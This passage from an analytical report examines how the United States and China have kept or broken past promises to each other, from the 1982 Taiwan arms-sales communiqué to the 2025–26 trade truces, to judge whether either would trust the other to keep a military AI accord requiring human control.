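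This pattern suggests that respondents worried about what the next government would do. The text they read mentioned abortion, guns, taxes and welfare but not foreign policy, so they drew the conclusion about agreements themselves. Myrick argues that new agreements suffer more than old ones because they are harder to create, and a partner may decide the effort isn't worthwhile if the next president is likely to withdraw.

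The effects were small, and respondents had little confidence to begin with. Most of the control group expected American help if Britain were in danger, but most also thought the United States no longer kept its commitments to foreign countries. Myrick surveyed only one country, in the middle of Trump's first term. Adversaries may react more strongly, or they may already expect so little of the United States that news of American divisions would change nothing.

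### Hawks and arms control

An agreement may depend on the signing president's reputation at home as well as abroad. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argues that hawkish presidents win support for arms control more easily. Sceptical senators are more likely to believe a hawk who says a treaty is safe. A dovish president has to offer them more for their support, often in military spending.

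Senate votes fit this account. The Senate approved Richard Nixon's ABM Treaty by 88 to 2, Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5 and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0. It approved Obama's New START by 71 to 26, after he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and it rejected the nuclear test ban that Clinton had signed. Growing division between the parties probably explains some of the difference, because New START came much later than the first two treaties.

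Trump could therefore probably win support for an accord with China more easily than a Democratic president could. That support might not help the accord last, since Republican presidents signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties and later Republican presidents withdrew from all three.

### Judging China by the same test

Xi Jinping has led China since November 2012. The American presidency has changed hands three times since then, and each new president had campaigned against the policies of the last. Xi has no such rival, and in 2018 China removed its two-term limit on the presidency. An American negotiator can reasonably expect the leader who approves a Chinese promise to remain in charge of keeping it for some years.

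The same concentration of power means that nobody in China could readily stop Xi from changing his mind. China's constitution is clearer than the American one about who can end a treaty, because it gives the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, the power to ratify and end treaties. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide, and the full congress has never voted down a proposal they put before it. A Chinese leader who left a treaty would not face even the lawsuits and hostile committee chairmen that an American president can expect.

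Foreign governments might also get less warning of a Chinese reversal. The American exits from the Iran agreement and the INF Treaty followed years of public complaint. Chinese leaders rarely argue about policy in public or explain why they have changed it. In October 2022 Xi praised China's strict "zero-Covid" policy at a party congress. Less than two months later the government dropped most of it, calling the change an adjustment and saying little about how it had decided. Arms control is a different kind of policy, but a treaty partner would have similar difficulty predicting a reversal.

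Chinese leaders may also pay some attention to public opinion, as Schweinberger argued. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015 to find out whether they would disapprove if their government broke its word. In the first two rounds, respondents read about one country invading another. In some versions China stayed out, and in others it threatened to intervene and then backed down. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher after an empty threat than when China stayed out. The difference was 16 points in the American study whose design Li and Chen copied.

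The Chinese public was more forgiving when the government had gone further before retreating. If China had sent forces into action and then withdrawn without casualties, disapproval rose by only about 7 points, compared with 23 points in the American study.

A third round is closer to arms control because it concerned a promise to cooperate. In it, China either stayed out of a United Nations peacekeeping mission or promised to take part and then broke the promise. Disapproval was on average 8.7 points higher when China broke the promise. Disapproval rose more when China sent peacekeepers and withdrew them early than when it never sent them, which suggests that respondents would not excuse a government just because it had complied for a while. Most of those who disapproved and gave a reason mentioned damage to China's reputation.

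Disapproval matters only if leaders have to take notice of it. When Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they disliked the government's foreign policy, 40 per cent said they could do nothing. Another 17 per cent would complain on social media, 11 per cent would complain to the government and 2 per cent would protest. Party members with degrees, the group most like the people who choose China's leaders, were the most willing to act. But Li and Chen recruited respondents online, so the sample was younger, better educated and more urban than the population. They also told respondents plainly that their government had broken its word, whereas a breach of a military AI accord might never become public.

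In McGillivray and Smith's terms, K is very high in China, and these surveys give little reason to lower that estimate. If American officials came to believe that Xi had broken an accord, they could not expect Chinese citizens to replace him, and their distrust would probably last as long as he stayed in power. His successor might get the fresh start that Jordan's neighbours gave King Hussein's son.

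Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has not publicly named a successor. A fifteen-year accord signed in 2027 would still be in force when he was 88, so it would probably have to survive a change of leader in China as well as several in the United States. American officials know roughly how Xi governs, but China has had no other leader since 2012, so they can't easily tell which of his habits a successor would share.

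## How the United States and China have kept promises to each other

American officials can judge how Xi would treat an accord by looking at the promises he has made to their presidents, and Chinese officials can look at what those presidents promised China. If Schmidt is right that governments learn mostly from direct experience, this record should matter more to them than anything the United States did to Russia. It is an imperfect guide to arms control, because most of these promises were political commitments and none limited either country's own weapons.

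### The 1982 communiqué on arms sales to Taiwan

When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, the two sides did not settle their dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan. China claims the island and wanted the sales to stop. Congress soon passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying the weapons Taiwan needs for its defence. In October 1981, according to the Arms Control Association (2012), China demanded a fixed date for ending the sales, and the United States refused.

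The United States and China reached a compromise on US arms sales to Taiwan in a joint communiqué on 17 August 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). The US government said it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan. It said its sales would not exceed those of the years since 1979 in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading over a period of time to a final resolution". China repeated that its policy was to strive for peaceful reunification.

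The two governments have never agreed on whether the American promise depended on the Chinese one. On the day of the communiqué, President Reagan wrote a private memo saying that American willingness to reduce arms sales to Taiwan was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. A month earlier, he had sent Taiwan what became known as the Six Assurances, which said, among other things, that the United States had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales or to consult Beijing before making them. The US government declassified the memo only in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan*, 2020). A Chinese government spokesman then called it "totally wrong and invalid" (China Daily, *37-year-old US memo on arms sales to Taiwan 'totally wrong and invalid'*).

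China's objection is reasonable, because a president cannot add a condition to a joint document by writing to his own cabinet. But the condition was partly public, since an American official told the Senate on the day of the communiqué that the United States would reassess its policy if China changed its own.

For about ten years the United States kept its promise in the communiqué to limit arms sales to Taiwan, at least by its own measure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accord Clears Way for New Arms Sales to Taiwan* describes a ceiling of about $820 million a year, a figure that does not appear in the communiqué. By the Arms Control Association's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, government sales agreements rose to $709 million in 1985 and fell to $474 million by 1991. But agreements had averaged about $430 million a year from 1980 to 1982, so a Chinese official who used those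 years as the baseline could say sales had grown.

In September 1992, during his re-election campaign, President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. He announced the sale at the Texas factory that built them, where the manufacturer had been planning to lay off 5,800 workers. Sales agreements for fiscal year 1993 reached $5.37 billion. American officials pointed out that China had just acquired advanced Russian fighters, and said the F-16s only replaced aircraft that Taiwan could no longer maintain. One official conceded in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Explain Taiwan Arms Deal to China* (1992) that an allowance for replacements was "not written in the communique, but it's been our interpretation all along".

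China called the sale a violation. It then stopped attending talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on restraining arms sales to the Middle East. This was an early case of China abandoning arms control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan.

Neither government has revoked the 1982 communiqué, in which the United States promised to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. In 1994 the Senate passed a measure that would have removed the communiqué's limits on sales, but President Clinton's officials persuaded Congress to weaken it. Annual sales agreements stayed below $820 million from 1994 to 2008, then reached $3.17 billion in 2009, and in December 2025 President Trump approved a package worth $11 billion. Meanwhile, China greatly increased its military activity around Taiwan, and the United States cites this as a reason its promise no longer applies.

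After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump put a further arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion, on hold and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026). *Arms, chips and communiqués* reports that China is believed to have threatened to cancel the September summit in Washington if the United States approved the sale. Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, write that China takes the delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of American sales. They think Trump's discussions with Xi conflict with the spirit of the Six Assurances, although his officials insist that policy has not changed. The United States was therefore showing some of the restraint on arms sales that it had promised China in 1982, but as a favour that Trump could withdraw.

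### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

For years before 2015, American officials accused Chinese hackers of stealing trade secrets from American companies to help Chinese competitors. The United States accepts that governments hack each other for national security, and does so itself, but considers hacking for commercial gain unacceptable. Burke (2021) writes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that no Chinese leader had acknowledged this distinction before 2015.

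The United States first applied pressure through the courts, charging five Chinese military officers in May 2014 with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber security. Chinese officials also pointed to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. American officials said that such operations served national security and did not help American firms.

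At the end of August 2015, The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing unprecedented sanctions on Chinese companies and people who had profited from the thefts. Xi was due to visit Washington a few weeks later, and he sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead of him. After all-night talks, the two sides reportedly reached "substantial agreement". The administration put the sanctions on hold but kept them as an option, Fortune (2015) reported. On 16 September Obama was still calling the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* quotes this remark and his threat of countermeasures.

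On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to hold talks twice a year on how well this was working. Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and that the United States could still impose sanctions, including for past thefts (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

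The best public data on what followed come from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the report's main finding was that the groups had broken into 60 to 70 networks a month in 2014 and fewer than ten a month since the autumn of 2015. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a count of fewer than five for May 2016.

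The intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so it cannot have caused most of the decline. The American pressure that led to the agreement may have contributed. The charges against the five officers came just before the decline, and a FireEye analyst interviewed in Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) mentioned those charges, the threat of sanctions and private companies' exposure of Chinese hackers. Xi also had his own reasons to restrain the hackers. He was fighting corruption, including officers' use of state equipment for private crime, and bringing the armed forces' cyber units under central control.

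FireEye's figures are also an imperfect measure of compliance. They count break-ins that one company could see, including some outside the United States, and do not show what the hackers took or who received it. In *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, Segal accepts that overall hacking had probably declined but warns that the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. They may also have moved to other targets, since another security company reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

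### The American charge that China broke the cyber agreement

On 8 November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who had been Trump's cyber security coordinator, said publicly that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The Washington Times (2018) also quotes him as saying that the agreement "had a marked impact" but that Chinese behaviour had worsened over the previous year. At the same event Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said that related Chinese attacks had fallen by more than 90 per cent in the months after the agreement, but that the hackers had since returned. In December the United States charged two more Chinese citizens with hacking companies on behalf of a Chinese intelligence agency. China denied that its government had taken part in or supported such thefts.

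However, CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), a commentary from an American think tank published seven months before Joyce spoke, found little evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement. To prove a breach, an accuser must show that a company was hacked, that the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported the theft, and that it meant to help businesses. The think tank suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to use hackers whose links to the state were easier to deny.

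The distinction between commercial and military secrets is just as hard to apply. If hackers steal the design of a jet engine, a state manufacturer could use it for both fighters and airliners. Burke notes that Chinese leaders may have considered such thefts a matter of national security, and that the Trump administration made that argument easier by treating economic security as part of national security.

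Burke also suggests that Xi may have seen the agreement as a personal promise to Obama that ended when Trump took office. This would reverse McGillivray and Smith's argument, since a change of leader would have ended good relations instead of repairing them. But Chinese and American officials reaffirmed the agreement in October 2017, nine months into Trump's presidency, so China had at least not said by then that it had lapsed.

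China may also have had less to lose by 2018. The United States had promised only the same restraint in return, and the main benefit to China was avoiding sanctions. In August 2017 the Trump administration began an investigation into Chinese technology practices, including hacking, that led to the first of several rounds of tariffs in July 2018. Once the United States was punishing China anyway, the threat of punishment was a weaker reason to hold back. The timing fits, but Joyce's account puts the hackers' return at around the start of this period, so it may have had other causes.

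### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

At the same news conference in September 2015, Xi spoke about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China was building artificial islands on reefs that several of its neighbours also claim. He said the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization".

Satellite images published in December 2016 showed anti-aircraft guns on China's outposts in the islands. In May 2018 American media reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the outposts, and the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. Many American officials have since cited Xi's words as a broken promise.

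Chinese officials reply that China has a right to defend its own territory, and that modest defences do not amount to militarisation. They accuse the United States of militarising the region by sending warships close to the islands, as it did with a destroyer a month after Xi spoke. Xi had also described an intention, which is weaker than a promise, and neither government had defined "militarisation". Still, anti-ship missiles are hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of his statement, which he made in front of an American president who had just complained about militarisation.

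Xi made the cyber promise and the Spratly statement on the same day. The United States had threatened sanctions over hacking but nothing comparable over the islands, and China restrained itself only on hacking. The sanctions threat may not explain the difference, because China regards the islands as its own territory and might have armed them whatever the United States threatened.

### The Phase One trade deal

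In January 2020, after nearly two years of imposing tariffs on each other, the two governments signed the Phase One agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. It also promised better protection for intellectual property and easier access for American farm products and financial firms. The United States halved one set of tariffs and cancelled another that was about to start, but left most of the rest in place.

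The economist Chad Bown, who tracked the purchases at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, concluded in 2022 that China had bought 58 per cent of what it promised. That was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, so it had bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised. China bought 83 per cent of its target for farm products, the highest share of any category, and 37 per cent of its target for energy, the lowest.

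China's commerce ministry blamed the shortfall in purchases on the pandemic, the global recession and broken supply chains. The pandemic did cut Chinese spending on American travel and education, and Boeing could deliver few aircraft because regulators had grounded its 737 MAX. Bown thought the targets were unrealistic from the start. China carried out many of its other promises. By October 2020, American officials counted at least 50 of the 57 technical changes to farm trade as complete. In an April 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said it had honoured the agreement and the United States had broken it, partly by tightening export controls.

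If talks about a complaint failed, the agreement allowed the United States to raise tariffs. China could not retaliate if the United States had acted in good faith, but it could leave the agreement on 60 days' notice. President Biden's trade representative complained about the shortfall in purchases in October 2021, but the administration never used this provision. It also kept most of the older tariffs, which therefore applied whether or not China met its targets. The Trump administration opened a formal investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, nearly four years after the deadline for the purchases and days before Trump was due to meet Xi.

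### Military channels and arms control talks

Under an agreement in place since 1998, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but political quarrels have disrupted it much more easily. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the next of these meetings, a conversation between senior commanders and a regular round of talks between defence officials. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and several other subjects.

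The channels were therefore mostly closed when they might have been useful. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous or coercive Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. China says that the United States caused the break by ignoring warnings about Pelosi's visit, and that American military flights near the Chinese coast create the danger. Xi and Biden agreed to restore the channels when they met in California in November 2023. Senior officers spoke the next month, and the maritime safety meetings resumed in April 2024.

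American and Chinese officials held their first arms control talks in almost five years in Washington on 6 November 2023, where the Americans suggested measures such as notifying each other of missile launches. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example by refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disagreements with the United States.

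China continued some cooperation on nuclear risk after it suspended the talks. It told the United States in advance when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and two months later Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China had never promised a second round of talks, so it broke no promise by suspending them. But the suspension shows that China treats talks about weapons as something the United States must earn by its conduct over Taiwan, whereas American officials see them as most necessary when relations are bad.

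At the Washington summit of September 2026, the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that China agreed to keep these channels open during a dispute over Taiwan.

### The trade truces of 2025 and 2026

By April 2025 the United States had raised its new tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had responded with tariffs of 125 per cent and limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In Geneva on 12 May, the United States agreed to cut its tariffs to 30 per cent for 90 days, and China agreed to cut its tariffs to 10 per cent for the same period and suspend its other countermeasures.

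On 30 May, less than three weeks after the Geneva agreement, Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" it. His officials said China was approving rare earth exports too slowly. China replied that the United States had broken the agreement first, by warning companies against using Huawei's AI chips, stopping sales of chip-design software to China and announcing that it would revoke Chinese students' visas. The Geneva statement did not mention chips, software or visas. In June the two sides met again in London. China sped up its approvals, the United States lifted the software ban, and in August they extended the truce until November.

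The agreement nearly collapsed before then. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, both governments suspended their new restrictions for a year, along with special fees on each other's ships. The United States also halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the drug fentanyl, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

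Both governments carried out most of this. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised for the year but was falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The White House also wanted rare earth shipments to "return to appropriate levels", which suggests that China's licensing was still restricting some of them.

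The leaders agreed that month to extend the truce by two months, and on 9 November each government published the measures it would keep suspended until 10 January 2027. China's list included a 24 per cent tariff (Yicai Global, *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*) and export controls on 16 American organisations. The United States continued to suspend its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted firms. Chinese experts quoted in Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

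A week later the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely in other countries. China cannot easily import the best American chips, but its companies can rent them in foreign data centres. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the rule requires a licence to ship such chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the United States sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China.

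China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two sides. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Neither ministry named a term that the United States had broken. An American official could answer that remote access was not on the list of measures the truce suspended, and a Chinese official could reply that a truce is worth little if one side may add any restriction the list omits. Trump still met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department issued the rule.

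### Penalties, measurement and Taiwan

| Promise | Penalty for breaking it | Could the other side check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce arms sales to Taiwan (United States, 1982) | None agreed | Yes, but the two sides disagreed about the conditions | Sales stayed under the American ceiling for a decade, then far exceeded it |
| No hacking for commercial gain (both, 2015) | Threat of American sanctions | Only in part | Intrusions stayed low for about two years |
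| No militarisation of the Spratlys (Xi's stated intention, 2015) | None | Yes, but nobody had defined the term | Missiles reported by 2018 |
| Extra purchases (China, 2020) | American tariffs, never imposed for this | Yes | China bought 58 per cent of the total |
| Regular military meetings (both, since 1998) | None | Yes | China stopped them from August 2022 until after the November 2023 summit |
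| Trade truces (both, 2025–26) | Tariffs and export controls on both sides | Mostly | Renewed several times despite accusations |

Penalties seem to have helped when the other government was ready to impose them. Each government could hurt the other within days by reviving measures it had suspended under the trade truces, and both kept renewing the truces. China restrained its hackers while American sanctions were a credible threat. The Phase One penalty did little, probably because the United States kept most of its tariffs in place regardless and never showed that it would add more.

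The truces also gave both governments a reason to prepare new penalties. In the autumn of 2025, each announced a severe restriction shortly before their leaders met, then agreed to suspend it in return for the other doing the same. Such a truce may last as long as the two sides can hurt each other about equally, but it does not depend on trust and probably does little to build it.

The evidence that measurable promises are kept better is weaker. China missed its Phase One purchase target by a wide margin, and although nobody disputed how much it had bought, that did not settle who was to blame. Within the trade truces, however, the two governments kept the easily checked promises better than the vague ones. They left the suspended tariff increases suspended, but quarrelled about how quickly officials issued licences and what the leaders had understood each other to mean. Wording caused trouble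 even where the facts were visible. Satellites could photograph missiles in the Spratlys, but the photographs could not show what Xi had meant by "militarisation".

Disputes over Taiwan have done the most damage to talks about weapons. China broke off discussions because of Taiwan in 1992, 2022 and 2024, each time giving up meetings that the United States probably valued more than China did. In August 2022 it also stopped cooperating on climate change and drugs, but it did not renounce the Phase One trade agreement. Promises unrelated to Taiwan also failed, so keeping a subject separate from Taiwan does not guarantee that promises about it will last. In 2026 the two governments hardly kept Taiwan separate. Trade and military talks went ahead while Trump held back the arms package for Taiwan, and the Associated Press' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese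 professor who expects the sales to resume eventually. Nobody can yet say whether the truce or the new military channels would survive if they did.

A handful of cases cannot prove any of these patterns. The promises differed in subject and importance, and the same two leaders made several of them. Relations between the countries may also explain both why some promises had strong backing and why they lasted. Famous quarrels are also easier to find than promises that both sides kept. In December 2018, for instance, Xi promised Trump that China would control all variants of fentanyl, and it did so the following May. Direct shipments of the finished drug from China to the United States fell sharply, although Chinese companies kept selling the ingredients to producers in Mexico.

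## Whether either side would expect the other to keep a military AI accord

The United States and China have quarreled over several of their promises to each other because they interpreted the same words differently. They have agreed on very little wording about military AI, and the only public source for their broadest understanding on the subject is a television interview with one American official.

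### The commitments in writing

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' written accounts included this, along with a vaguer line about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, had urged China and Russia to do the same.

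The Lima statement is a political commitment that covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. The American policy that the Pentagon set out in 2022 was broader. It was to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Under the Lima wording, a program could read the radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response. Even if the president had only a few minutes to agree, both governments could still say that a human had decided.

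Talks on AI more generally made little progress under Biden. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the two governments never held a second round. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart the talks and created boards on trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argued that the boards left AI and military technology "outside the room".

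By September the trade negotiators had taken up AI, though not its military uses. They held a first dialogue on it during a round of economic talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster, named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the two leads. Both are economic officials who do not command any forces.

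When Xi's visit to Washington ended that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", meaning "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is almost the same. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The next session is due "by November" according to the White House and "in November" according to Xinhua.

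Neither version mentions armed forces or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said he wanted to discuss the risks of runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

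The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An accident involving an autonomous warship could fall under either the AI safety channel or the military one, and published information does not make clear which.

### The understanding that Bessent described

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes two narrower versions from the same interview, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

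These versions would have different effects. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid using the guns this way, while a rule about major operations probably would not. Bessent introduced the last version with "when it says", which might suggest a written text exists, but neither government has published one.

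The Chinese account of the meeting does not record the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The statement is Xi's alone and is not specifically about armed forces. China may still accept what Bessent described, since it argued in a 2021 position paper that weapons should stay under human control. But an American official who later accused China of breaking the understanding would have no Chinese text of it to quote.

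Trump's remarks make the understanding harder to interpret. He said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that the two leaders had differed in much the same way in Washington. More than a week after Shenzhen, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

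It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But on 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for November, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

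### Declarations with other countries

The United States and China have also had several chances to endorse rules on military AI alongside other governments. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" that committed them to little more than further discussion.

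At the same summit the United States proposed its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will, among other things, test military AI properly, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft included human control over nuclear weapons, but the version the United States opened for endorsement that November left this out. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration, but China had not. It is not legally binding and gives governments no way to check one another's compliance.

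The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". Around 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead.

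In three years the two countries went from both endorsing a weak text to both refusing a somewhat stronger one. A government might refuse because it expects its rivals to cheat or because it wants to keep its own options open, and an outsider cannot tell which. The American refusal also fits Trump's general dislike of multilateral rules. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and a few days later his government announced the dialogue with China. Refusing a text at a meeting of 85 governments therefore does not rule out a bilateral accord, but such an accord would have no wider set of rules to support it.

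### What people on each side say they expect

Apparently no one has published a poll or expert survey on whether the United States or China would keep a military AI accord. Schweinberger's experiments come closest, because they included broken military promises, but they measured support for trade agreements. The remaining evidence is what officials and analysts have said, and most of them were discussing AI cooperation in general.

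Bessent is the most confident. He told CNBC that the military understanding was one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and that competition over AI would not affect it. He had helped negotiate with China, so he had good reason to say this. In the same interview he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

Prescott (2026), a Carnegie Endowment analyst who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, is much more doubtful in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*. Prescott writes that the incident channel may amount to Bessent and his Chinese counterpart agreeing to pick up their phones, and cites a Wired report that a more formal version had neither Trump's approval nor "explicit sign-on from China". After meeting Xi in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the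 same position. Prescott still thinks some kind of understanding, even one the two countries carried out in parallel, could reduce the risk.

Singer, also at Carnegie, is more hopeful about small agreements. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the Washington summit, continues with a warning not to count the two leaders out either. At the other extreme, Dodge and Hochberg expect nobody in China to obey an AI treaty.

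A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said after the September summit that China was willing to continue the dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the May summit. Jiang's proposal that the leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons is more cautious, because it suggests that Xi's statement with Biden does not by itself settle the matter with Trump.

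*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of Chinese doubts. Xiao, the deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, writes that both countries understand the danger of losing control of military AI but do not trust each other to show restraint. Officials therefore judge any proposal first by whether it would help the other side. Xiao considers "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic for now and recommends limited technical cooperation, such as sharing information about accidents and keeping channels open in a crisis. This cooperation is meant to make miscalculation less likely, whether or not trust follows.

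Xiao also thinks the two countries have different ideas of how trust arises. In Xiao's account, Western security officials expect rules and openness to build it gradually. Chinese officials more often treat trust as a condition for cooperation, and think formal cooperation on sensitive technology is not worth the risk without it. If Xiao is right, negotiations could stall before the two sides discuss terms, because American officials would propose inspections to build trust and Chinese officials would want some trust before allowing them. But Dong, also at Tsinghua, calls the advice to rebuild trust first a mistake, so this is not the only Chinese view.

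None of these people gives a probability that the other side would comply, but their recommendations are a clue to what they expect. Apart from those who oppose any deal, nearly all favour dialogue, crisis channels and statements of principle, and either country would lose little if the other broke these commitments. Few propose that either country give up a weapon.

### Four commitments compared

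An accord could contain several different promises, and the table answers four questions about each of the most likely ones. The answers are judgements, because none of these commitments has yet been tested in a crisis.

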